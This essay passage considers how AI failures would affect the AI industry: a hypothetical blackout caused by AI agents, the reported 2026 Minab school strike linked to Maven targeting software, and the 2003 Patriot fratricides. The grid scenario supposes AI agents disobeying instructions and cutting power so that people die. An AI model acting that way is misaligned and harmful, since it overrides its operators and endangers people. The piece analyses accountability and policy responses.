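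The grid failure would be far more dangerous to the industry. Suppose that AI agents balancing supply and demand cut off a region during a winter storm, and several hundred people died of cold or in hospitals without power. A similar disaster in Texas in February 2021, which did not involve AI, killed 246 people by the state's official count. The grid operator fired its chief executive but kept running the grid, because Texas had no other operator. AI would be easier to replace, since operators could go back to their earlier software, and it would lose that job much as the shuttle lost satellite launches.

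The consequences for other AI companies would depend on what investigators found. If the agents had acted on a bad sensor reading, Congress could require two sensors and human approval. If they had disobeyed instructions and nobody could explain why, officials would have to suspect every model trained in a similar way. An industry-wide pause in training would then be a real possibility, though it would probably need a new law. The president could veto it, but hundreds of American deaths might persuade him to sign it or persuade enough of Congress to override him. Even a long pause would be unlikely to end frontier AI, because too many businesses would still be using the models already on sale.

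The military case has already happened, at least in part. On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry, so most of the details come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

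The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, after cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some officers relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting software, and expected it to catch outdated intelligence. Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

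Everyone involved could blame someone else. The American commander said that humans made the final decisions, and Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress wrote to the Pentagon about the strike. Palantir then built tools to recheck intelligence about targets, which suggests that it expected the military to keep using Maven. Like the villagers of Palomares, the families in Minab controlled nothing the program needed.

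American or allied deaths would probably cause more trouble, but not enough to end the use of AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system's software. The Army changed its procedures, and the missile is still in service.
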